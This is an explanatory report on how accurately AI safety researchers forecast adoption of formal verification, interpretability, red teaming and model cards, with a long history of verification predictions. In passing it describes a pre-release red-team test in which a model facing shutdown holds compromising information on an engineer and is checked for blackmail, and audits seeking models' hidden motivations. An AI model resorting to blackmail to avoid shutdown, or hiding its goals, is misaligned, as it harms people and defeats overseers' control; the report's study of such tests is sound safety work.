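# How well AI safety researchers predict the adoption of their own techniques

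## What is predicted and what counts as uptake

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Much of their output consists of techniques for testing a model, examining its internal workings, proving something about it, or documenting it. A technique does little good until people other than its inventors use it, and its advocates (those who invented it or publicly promote it) often predict in print that others will.

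Suppose a foundation can fund one more line of alignment research, and an applicant writes, "Within a few years this will become standard practice." If that claim is reliable, it is a strong reason to fund the work, but it might also be a reason to spend the money elsewhere, since a technique that is bound to spread may not need the help. To decide how much weight to give the claim, the foundation must know whether the applicant was making a prediction, what would count as "standard", and how often such claims have been right in the past.

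### Four techniques

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes how Apple engineers proved that their code for two new cryptographic algorithms does what the published standards require. In an early version, they found a missing step that could have produced wrong output in rare cases and that they say conventional tests would not have caught. The property proved can also be very simple. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which programmers write rules about who may do what in an application. The team proved, among other things, that the system refuses any request to which a "forbid" rule applies, whatever the "permit" rules allow.

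Interpretability is a family of methods for working out what a trained model computes internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing more text, and nobody can read these numbers directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores. They tried this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated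 into English but the answers had not.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such test, which the company runs before releasing a model. In a simulated workplace, the model encounters an engineer's plan to shut it down and compromising information about that engineer. The testers then check whether it resorts to blackmail.

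A model card is a short structured document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and included a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists fun uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and rules out using the program to judge people's emotions. It also breaks down the test results by age and gender. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

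### Forecasts, goals, recommendations and conditionals

An advocate of outside red teaming might write any of the following (all four are invented):

- Forecast: "By the end of 2028, at least four of the five AI developers with the highest revenue will have outside red teams test every major model before release."
- Goal: "We aim to have outside red teams testing every major model by the end of 2028."
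- Recommendation: "Developers should have outside red teams test every major model."
- Conditional: "If automated testing becomes cheap, developers will have outside red teams test every major model."

Only a forecast can be right or wrong as it stands. People often have good reason to set goals that they think they have a one in three chance of reaching, so a missed goal does not mean that anyone believed something false. A recommendation can be excellent even if no developer follows it.

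The conditional causes more trouble because it sounds like a forecast. If testing stays expensive, nobody can score it, and a reader who forgets the "if" will overestimate the chance of uptake. Suppose the advocate thinks uptake is 80% likely if testing becomes cheap and 5% likely if it does not, and that the chance of cheap testing is 30%. The overall chance of uptake is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%, about a third of the 80% the reader is likely to remember.

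Papers mix recommendations, conditional claims and forecasts within a few pages. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers publish a card with each model they release. They say that if cards become standard, users will be able to compare models. They also make something close to a forecast when they say it is unlikely, "at least in the near term", that anyone could standardize cards well enough to prevent misleading ones. Citing the paper as a prediction that model cards would become standard mistakes a recommendation for a forecast.

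No one can score even a true forecast without a date, a population and a threshold. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote in December that formal verification is "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future". This is clearly a forecast, but it has no date. The population could be all programmers or only the makers of medical devices and aircraft, and "mainstream" could mean one project in twenty or half of them. An enthusiast and a sceptic could look at the same figures in 2032 and both conclude they were right. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, likewise complained that pundits give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so no one can assess their accuracy.

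The choice of population alone can change whether a forecast looks right. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said that the iPhone had no chance of getting "any significant market share". Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* puts the iPhone's share at 42% of smartphones in the United States but 6% of mobile phones worldwide, so the remark looks absurd only by the first measure. The threshold for counting something as adopted matters as much. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, events that are months apart.

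A forecast with a precise date can also be too loosely defined. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. According to *types of specification problems in forecasting*, they still needed an arbiter because they had not settled what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which the forecasting website Metaculus gives to people who submit questions, includes a useful check of whether a clairvoyant given the question could say definitely if the event happened.

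Kleppmann's forecast would be specific enough to score if it read, for instance, "By 31 December 2030, at least 100 of the 500 most downloaded open-source packages will come with a computer-checked proof of some property." Kleppmann might reasonably object that "mainstream" meant something else. Anyone who scores an old, vague forecast has to supply the missing parts, so the verdict depends partly on the scorer. Metaculus suggests breaking a vague theme into several specific questions, which at least makes those choices visible.

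An advocate who publicly predicts that everyone will soon use a technique may persuade some people to start using it. Advocates therefore have a reason to publish confident forecasts, whatever they privately expect.

### Levels of uptake and depth of use

Uptake here means use of a technique by people other than its inventors, in work that matters to them. There are different levels of uptake, and a prediction that a technique "will become standard" could refer to more than one of them. The examples in the table are about an imaginary tool that scans a model for hidden instructions.

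| Level of uptake | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research only | Several universities publish papers about the scanner |
| 1 | One organisation uses it in real work | One developer scans each model before release |
| 2 | Several leading organisations use it routinely | Four of the five largest developers scan every model |
| 3 | A whole field expects it, or the law requires it | Regulators or customers refuse any model without a scan report |

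Some cases are borderline. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders (the tool that traced the Russian answers to bad data) in safety audits of two models before release. The audits were real work, but the tool's inventors also work at Anthropic. The tool reached level 1 if colleagues outside the inventing team relied on it, but it is still at level 0 if the inventors ran it themselves.

The level also depends on the field. Apple reports more than 15 years of extensive formal verification in chip design, while Kleppmann describes it as uncommon among industrial software engineers. Before measuring uptake, someone also has to decide what counts as the same technique. Anthropic (2026) publishes a summary table and a much longer system card for each of its models, and the total can change a good deal depending on whether either is treated as a model card in the 2018 sense.

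Depth of use is separate from level of uptake. It is the extent to which people apply a technique in the way its authors said made it useful, rather than only in name. It corresponds to what health researchers call fidelity. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) defines fidelity as the degree to which people deliver a programme as its designers intended. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) lists fidelity separately from adoption (the decision or action to use something) and penetration (the share of eligible people who receive it), which together roughly correspond to level of uptake.

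People can adopt a technique without carrying it out properly. *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013) studied two parts of a checklist that surgical teams at the Geneva University Hospitals go through aloud, the Time Out and the Sign Out. Teams held them 99% of the time. An item counted as properly checked only if one person confirmed it and another validated it. By that standard, teams completed every item in 13% of Time Outs and 3% of Sign Outs. Hospitals' own reports may not show this difference. Colorado hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated inconsistent use. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) used trained observers to examine how teams used it.

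Counting published model cards could overstate their uptake. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a model's errors on one group, such as older men. If every developer published a card but none broke down the results, a count would show full adoption even though the cards lacked the part that was supposed to help.

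Cedar shows that depth can be a matter of degree. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Cedar, about 1,700 lines long, and proved their theorems about that version. Customers run a different program of nearly 16,000 lines, which the engineers compare with the simplified version on millions of random inputs. The proof work found four bugs, and the random testing found another 21. This falls short if advocates of formal verification promised a proof about the running program, but it looks like full use if they promised more reliable software. The Apple team, by contrast, proved theorems about the code it ships, but assumed that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, works correctly.

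### Base rates and calibration

Past cases can help to judge a forecast once it is clear enough to score. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone chose as comparable, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a funder finds 20 old forecasts, each giving a different safety technique an 80% chance of reaching level 2 within ten years. Four of the techniques did. The base rate is 20%, which is a sensible starting estimate for the next technique if the funder has no other information.

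Now suppose that in five of the 20 cases a large customer had already asked for the technique when the advocate wrote, and that three of the four successes were among those five. The base rate is then 3 in 5, or 60%, for a new technique with such a customer and 1 in 15, about 7%, for one without. The same record gives different base rates depending on the reference class. The narrower class fits the new case better, but it has only five examples, so one different outcome would shift the rate by 20 percentage points. All of these rates also depend on the funder having found failures as easily as successes. Otherwise, the way cases entered the sample distorts the rates, which is called a selection effect.

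Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. These advocates said 80% twenty times and were right four times. They would have been right about 16 times if they were well calibrated, so they were badly overconfident. A single case could not have shown this, because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% is still wrong one time in five.

Funders need more than good calibration. Someone who answered "20%" for every technique on the list would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them.

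### Whether it works and whether anyone uses it

Advocates of a technique tend to know a lot about whether it works, but whether other people will use it depends on cost, habit, customers and law. Formal verification of software is an example. By 2009, researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct. Kleppmann reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines, or about half a working day per line of the program. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs, while developers would have to pay for the proofs.

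Kleppmann's own forecast is largely about that second question. He argues that AI will make proofs much cheaper, and that developers will want them because AI now writes so much code. The last obstacle would then be cultural, because engineers would still have to notice that the method has become practical. A forecaster could correctly predict the drop in cost and still be wrong about how engineers respond.

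It is still an open question whether interpretability methods will work and whether companies will adopt them. On the first question, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by researchers in the field, concludes that many problems must be solved before many of the scientific and practical benefits can arrive. Anthropic reports evidence on both questions for its natural language autoencoders. In one test, an auditor trying to discover a model's hidden motivation succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. But the tool writes hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for monitoring a model at large scale during training. This limitation may help considerably in predicting how many companies will adopt the tool, whereas the test result helps little.

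The fact that people use a technique also doesn't prove that it is valuable. Of the 400 health studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, few tested whether better adoption or fidelity led to better health.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the funder's question. Advocates of all four techniques have made dated statements that readers can compare with later events. Researchers have counted published model cards and similar documents, which helps measure the level of uptake and, when they also read the contents, its depth. Surveys record what researchers expected of their field at a given moment. AI companies have published safety plans with deadlines. These are mostly goals rather than predictions, but readers can check whether the companies met them. In other fields, people have scored forecasts by inventors and investigators against outcomes, which provides a base rate if those fields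 are a suitable reference class.

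## Formal verification: predictions since 1969 and what happened

Formal verification has a longer record of predictions than interpretability, red teaming or model cards. Much of that record comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published a method for proving programs correct in 1969 and discussed who would use it several times over the next forty years.

### Hoare's forecast of 1969

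*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) based the method on statements of the form P {Q} R, which mean that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes. A few rules let a programmer combine statements about parts of a program into a statement about the whole.

Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to zero. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. At the start, x = r + y × q, because r is x and q is zero. Each round lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the equation still holds. The program stops only when r is smaller than y, so q and r are then the correct quotient and remainder for any x and y, not just for a pair that someone has tested.

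The formal version takes 12 lines, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious". He also noted that the rules cannot show that a program stops. If y is zero, this program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem is still true because it only applies if the program finishes.

Hoare wrote that proofs of substantial programs "will not become widespread until considerably more powerful proof techniques become available", and that they would not be easy even then. But he predicted that the advantages "will eventually outweigh the difficulties" because programming errors were becoming more expensive. This prediction can't be refuted because it has no date. His remark about proof techniques is more useful because later readers can check whether the obstacle he named is still there.

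Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled that he had expected no widespread industrial use of formal verification until after he retired. He retired in 1999 and considered the expectation entirely fulfilled. He also said this expectation was why he left industry for a university in 1968, which suggests he took it seriously. Still, a private expectation reported forty years later is weaker evidence than one published at the time.

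### The dispute of 1979

Some advocates were much bolder. The designers of Euclid, a 1970s programming language intended for verification, wrote that they expected "all Euclid programs to be verified", so they made no special provision for run-time errors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, quoted this remark and compared it to people's confidence in the Titanic.

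De Millo and colleagues based their main argument on why mathematicians believe theorems. A published proof can be wrong, and one proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough for any map) stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a result because many of them read the proof, explain it to colleagues, find other versions and use the result in their own work. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and concluded that "program verification is bound to fail".

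They had practical objections too:

- Somebody has to turn informal wishes into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step.
- Real specifications are huge. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates.
- Programs change all the time, and a proof about one version may not carry over to the next.
- Even if somebody built an automatic verifier, it would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program, because every large program has faults.

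Many of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) supported De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, and some writers added their own forecasts. Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia suspected that no major Euclid program would ever be verified "by man, woman, child, beast, or machine". Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, expected automatic verifiers to become a "historical curiosity". Turner argued that a formal specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree, and both may differ from what the customer wanted.

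Richard Hill of the research company A.C. Nielsen had spent ten years developing and using statistical software, and could not recall one case in which a proof would have been useful. Hill would "much rather" have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of the time spent on maintenance and enhancement. Users mostly wanted their programs to do more. Hill's letter is about demand, which most of the other writers ignored, and its argument has held up.

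Advocates of verification replied. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, Edsger Dijkstra called the central claim of an earlier version of the paper "obviously wrong", since everyone knew of programs that they trusted much more because of a proof. Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) compared programmers who rely on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on some diagrams. In a later note on the letter, Lamport complained that De Millo and colleagues had set a reasonable engineering approach against a view that only the most naive advocates held, though he admitted that there were "quite a few" of those.

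By 2009, at least two counterexamples had refuted the 1979 forecast. One was seL4, an operating-system core whose proof took 20 person-years, and the other was CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct over a few person-years. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, contrasts CompCert with the forecast and describes Leroy's attempt as surprising, given how little precedent there was. The proof did affect people's confidence. In 2011, researchers tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and found that all of them sometimes produced wrong code. In CompCert, they found such errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover.

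A small, well-tested program can check a long proof that nobody reads, whereas De Millo and colleagues had assumed that people would have to read the proofs. People still have to read the specification, and that objection remains as strong as it was. The forecast also held up well for the billing and payroll systems they had in mind, and such software continued to ship without proofs for more than forty years after 1979.

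### Why software did well without proofs

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) described the problem he had set out to solve as "far less serious than predicted". He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only about ten. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code. He wrote that formal proof played only "a small direct role" in large-scale programming. He gave most of the credit for this reliability to ordinary engineering practices such as design reviews, thorough testing, fixing products already in use, and building in extra safeguards.

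Hoare had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew. In 2009 he said he had got this "spectacularly wrong", because he had not seen that testing also affects programmers. Those who keep failing tests improve or leave, and those who remain write better code. His 1969 forecast was about the cost of errors and the difficulty of proofs. To predict uptake, he would also have needed to predict how well testing would work.

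In the 1996 paper, Hoare described the history of science and engineering as full of false predictions and broken promises, which were now "needed just to maintain a declining flow of funds for research". He thought nobody should blame researchers when a prediction that had justified their funding failed, as long as the knowledge was there when industry needed it. That may be a fair standard for judging research, but it gives funders little reason to trust the predictions.

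Part of Hoare's method did spread, but for testing programs. His proofs need assertions, which are statements inserted in a program about what should be true at that point. When he joined Microsoft's research laboratory after 1999, he was surprised to find that Microsoft's programmers already used assertions to catch errors during overnight tests. They removed the slower ones before shipping the program to customers. A count of assertions would have shown wide uptake of an idea from the 1969 paper, even though almost none of it was for proofs.

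### Goals with deadlines, 2003 to 2008

Despite this, Hoare spent the next decade organising a new campaign. *The Verifying Compiler* (Hoare, 2003) proposed a tool that would check a program's correctness before running it. Hoare listed this idea among the old challenges of computer science as "abandoned in 1970s", but argued that computers and proof methods had improved enough to try again. The project might need a thousand person-years over ten years or more. If it succeeded, the compiler would be available "as a standard tool in some widely used programming productivity toolset". This is a good test of uptake, but Hoare didn't say how likely the project was to succeed.

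Hoare (2005), in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, wrote that "perhaps" an international effort could meet the challenge by its fiftieth anniversary, in about 2020. Hoare and Misra (2005), in *Verified software*, allowed twenty years to produce a collection of more than a million lines of verified code, along with the theory and tools needed for it. They treated getting professional programmers to use the tools as a separate job, to be done after the research. Their vision of a world in which programmers rarely make mistakes was for 20 to 50 years ahead, or 2025 to 2055.

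Hoare and Misra set a target of a million lines of verified code, but they allowed several levels of verification. The lowest is a proof that a program avoids one type of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The highest is a proof that it does everything its specification requires. Compilers for Rust, a newer language, routinely rule out many memory errors, so the target looks easy if such checks count. The best-known successes at the highest level are far smaller. The seL4 proof covered 8,700 lines, less than 1% of the target.

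*The Verified Software Initiative*, a draft manifesto by Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), sets out a fifteen-year research programme. It mostly states goals and says that the project "may well fail", but it also predicts that, in the next fifteen years, a number of ideas from the previous two decades "will have filtered into the mainstream". These include model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a system can reach, and SAT solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true.

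The deadline was therefore April 2022, or October 2023 counting from the conference that formally inaugurated the initiative. Shankar and Woodcock (2008) edited the conference papers, published as *Verified Software*. Readers of *The verified software initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2021) could get the date badly wrong, because this reprint retains the phrase "over the next fifteen years".

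The manifesto's forecast of mainstream adoption was about right for the ideas it lists, but the manifesto also described an industry that embraces verification at every stage of development, and that has not happened. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google includes formal methods in its development process and that Facebook has applied them to mobile apps. Microsoft has used related techniques to generate tests for programs as large as Excel. These tools mostly search for errors rather than prove that a program is correct. The computer scientist John Regehr wrote in a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, that lightweight formal methods are widely used but that full correctness proofs have not become a mainstream method at all.

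### Where organisations use proofs

Uptake of formal verification varies widely between industries. Chip design is one of the clearest successes. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Intel offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Chipmakers then invested heavily in formal methods, and by 2009 Intel had replaced much of the conventional testing of its Core i7 processor's calculating unit with proof. This is deep level 2 uptake. Chips are also easier to verify than software in one respect, because engineers can often describe them in simple logics where a computer can always determine whether a statement is true. Software usually needs richer logics, where a person may have to guide the proof.

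Railways have come closest to level 3. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, "highly recommends" formal methods for products that must meet the two highest safety levels. Engineers developed the control software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro with the B method, proving each step from specification to working code. Alstom used the same method to analyse the overall design of a train-control system that runs on about 100 metro lines. Research papers are a poor guide to this uptake. In a review of 328 papers on formal methods for railways, cited by ter Beek and colleagues, only 79 involved industry.

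Aviation has been slower to change its rules. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software has let manufacturers replace some tests with proofs, but does not require this. Airbus had already done so for parts of the A380's software. Regulators have often been sceptical of theorem proving as evidence that critical software is safe, so strict regulation does not automatically favour proof.

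Cloud companies have taken up formal methods more recently. Rod Chapman of Amazon Web Services told ter Beek and colleagues that automated reasoning lets the company establish properties for all users and configurations, which would be nearly impossible to test one by one. Huawei has applied formal methods to its cloud databases. This is level 1 uptake at several companies, and arguably level 2.

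The cost of failure explains much of this pattern, particularly when the developer bears it. Suppose a chipmaker thinks there is a 1% chance that a proof would prevent another loss of $475 million. It should be willing to pay up to $4.75 million for the proof. For a company that sells a photo-editing app, the same chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth only $500. Most software is closer to the photo app. Regulation can change the calculation by making developers demonstrate safety before they can sell a product. A proof is also worth more if the product changes slowly, because the proof stays useful for years.

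Hoare was roughly right that uptake of proofs would be slow, though wrong about what would bring it about. He had shared a general belief that fatal accidents would eventually persuade software managers to try proofs, but this never happened. When a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing. The software industry finally became interested in proofs because of hackers, a threat Hoare called "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". Attackers look for the rare cases that tests miss, so a program that works well for ordinary users may still be unsafe.

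The evidence on uptake is also biased, because ter Beek and colleagues want universities to teach formal methods and chose their examples using their own expertise. They call for more empirical studies of how industry uses these methods. They know of only one cost-benefit analysis of them that follows official guidelines, which concerns railways. Their examples show that industry uses formal methods in many fields, but not what share of projects use proofs or how many tried them and stopped. In a survey of 130 experts that they cite, most respondents said engineers' lack of training limits uptake.

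### Proofs that an AI system is safe

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that people could control very powerful AI by building systems that provably meet human requirements, and that this would soon be technically feasible. AI would write programs along with proofs about them. A simple checker would reject any faulty proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it. Interpretability would help by turning what a neural network had learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

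*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, set out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, an AI might control a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. The world model describes how each dose changes the level of the drug in the blood, and the specification sets a maximum level. The verifier proves that no sequence of doses the AI might choose will push the level above the maximum. If the model omits the fact that failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly, a patient with failing kidneys may die even though the proof is valid.

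A general-purpose assistant is much harder to verify, because a world model would have to cover how people react to what they read, and nobody has a formula for harm to a person. De Millo and colleagues made a similar objection in 1979, pointing out that the step from informal wishes to a formal specification must itself be informal. Hoare accepted this limit in 2009, writing that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification.

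Supporters can reply that Dalrymple and colleagues offer guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about the world. The guarantees can be probabilities, and the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Engineers already approve bridges and aircraft using imperfect models. Critics can also examine a written model and specification more easily than the numbers that make up a neural network. And some useful requirements are entirely digital, such as a rule that a chip must not run without a valid cryptographic permit.

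These replies are convincing for narrow systems, where an engineer can list most of the ways a pump could hurt someone and improve the model after each failure. The replies are less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people about anything, because the hard part is writing the specification, and better proof tools do little to help with that. No developer has released a large language model with a proof that it will not harm people, so uptake for general-purpose AI is still at level 0. This does not refute either paper, because Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that the approach would soon be feasible, not that companies would use it, and Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme.

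### AI that writes the proofs

Recent predictions about ordinary software are more modest. In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, essentially because it would remove the obstacle Hoare had named in 1969. Proofs suit AI well because a checker catches every invalid one, so failed attempts waste only computing time.

If AI cut the human effort in a proof by 99%, a proof like that of seL4 would take about ten weeks of one person's time instead of 20 years. Many companies would then weigh verification differently, but somebody would still have to decide what the program should do, write it down precisely and revise it whenever customers wanted something new. Hill complained about this part of the work in 1979. AI can draft specifications too, but a checker cannot determine whether a draft matches what the customer meant.

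For the same reason, AI's success at proving theorems in mathematics is only partial evidence about software. A famous theorem usually has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for years. De Millo and colleagues observed that an algorithm's specification can stay the same for centuries, while a working system's may change daily. A proof about a deployed system also rests on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the people who use it. Progress in mathematics shows that AI can find difficult proofs, which supports Kleppmann's claim about cost, but it is much weaker evidence that developers will want proofs.

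The deployed examples, Amazon's permission language Cedar and Apple's encryption code, are both fairly small components in which a flaw could affect a vast number of people, and both come from very large companies with specialist staff. Proofs already made economic sense in such cases before AI could write them. Kleppmann's forecast would have better support if small companies without such specialists proved properties of everyday software and kept doing so as the software changed.

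### Scoring the claims

The table gives the kind of statement, its deadline, and the level and depth of uptake by late 2026.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Deadline | Level reached | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare, 1969: advantages of proofs will outweigh the difficulties | Forecast | None ("eventually") | About 3 in railways, 2 in chip design, 0 or 1 for most software | Often full proofs, but only of critical parts |
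| Designers of Euclid, 1970s: all Euclid programs will be verified | Forecast | None | 0; the language did not catch on | None |
| De Millo and colleagues, 1979: verification is bound to fail | Forecast | None ("never") | Wrong for seL4 and CompCert, right so far for most business software | Full proofs in the counterexamples |
| Hoare, 2003: a verifying compiler as a standard tool | Conditional | Ten years or more | 2 for checks of simple properties, not reached for full correctness | Shallow |
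| Hoare and Misra, 2005: a million lines of verified code | Goal | 2025 | A research target, so no level applies | Depends on which proofs count |
| Hoare and colleagues, 2007: ideas from verification will enter the mainstream | Forecast | 2022 | 2 | Mostly finding errors, seldom full proofs |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023: provably safe AI will be feasible | Forecast of feasibility | None ("soon") | 0 for general-purpose AI | None |
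| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024: a framework for guaranteed safe AI | Proposal | None | 0 for general-purpose AI | None |
| Kleppmann, 2025: verification will become mainstream | Forecast | None ("foreseeable future") | Too early to score; 1 or 2 in security-critical components | Full proofs of small components |

Only the 2007 manifesto gives a date for a forecast of uptake, and the forecast is vague enough that both an optimist and a sceptic could cite it as support. The other deadlines are for goals or conditional predictions. Hoare never gave a probability, so his calibration can't be calculated from these documents.

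The documents are better evidence of why predictions succeeded or failed. They show that in 1969 Hoare correctly identified how much effort proofs take, underestimated testing and did not foresee hackers, which a table of hits and misses would have left out. But they can't show how often advocates in general are right. Hoare wrote or co-wrote the work in four of the nine rows, and people still read his old papers largely because he became famous. Many of the bolder advocates Lamport remembered have left little trace. The Euclid designers' forecast, one of the most confident and least successful in the table, is included only because their opponents quoted it.

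## Interpretability: predictions and what happened

The first popular tools for explaining machine learning were invented to help people decide when to trust a model's output, but engineers looking for faults used them most. Programmers at Microsoft similarly used Hoare's assertions for testing instead of proof.

### Explanation tools before 2020

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, a tool that explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, for example, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that debt mattered a lot for this applicant and age hardly at all.

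SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the credit for a prediction using a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Adding only this applicant's income raises the estimate to 70%, adding only the applicant's debts lowers it to 40%, and adding both gives 56%. Income raises the estimate by 20 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 18. The debts lower the estimate by 10 points if they are added first and 14 if they are added second, or 12 on average. The difference, 6 points, equals the gap between this applicant's estimate and the average applicant's.

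DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its goal was for users to understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. In most of the deployments they heard about, the organisation's own engineers used explanations to debug models. Few explanations reached the people whose loan or job applications a model had assessed. Organisations were using the techniques, but seldom to help outsiders decide whether to trust a decision.

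LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they fall outside interpretability as defined here, but they are the closest precedent. A forecaster who used them as a reference class in 2021 would have expected engineers inside AI companies to be the first to adopt new interpretability methods, mainly to find faults.

### Trying to reverse-engineer a model

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Researchers try to work out, part by part, how a neural network computes its answers. Chris Olah began this work at Google, continued it at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how early researchers found a "car detector" inside an image model and traced how it used wheel detectors that responded to the area below the car.

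Early statements about safety were cautious. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues, who compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a finished program. "If this were possible", they wrote, it could potentially help to explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. This statement is about how useful the work might be, not whether others would adopt it.

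Language models turned out to be harder to interpret than image models because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called features, in the space of a model's activations. It then rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of features:

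x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here each d is a feature and each a is its strength. Training penalises the gap between x and the rebuilt version, and penalises having many non-zero strengths, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would then correspond to a single concept. One of Anthropic's features represented musical genres that express discontent.

In October 2023, Anthropic's team announced promising results with this method on a small model and described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as engineering rather than science. The method did scale up, and Anthropic later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

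### Amodei's three claims

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the ideal tool to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power, then retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. The essay combines a goal, a forecast about what will be possible, and a forecast about use.

Amodei's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If he meant before 2027 begins, then as of early December 2026 Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss it. Even with natural language autoencoders, auditors in the company's own test usually failed to find a model's hidden motivation. If he meant by the end of 2027, the company has another year. He never said how likely success was.

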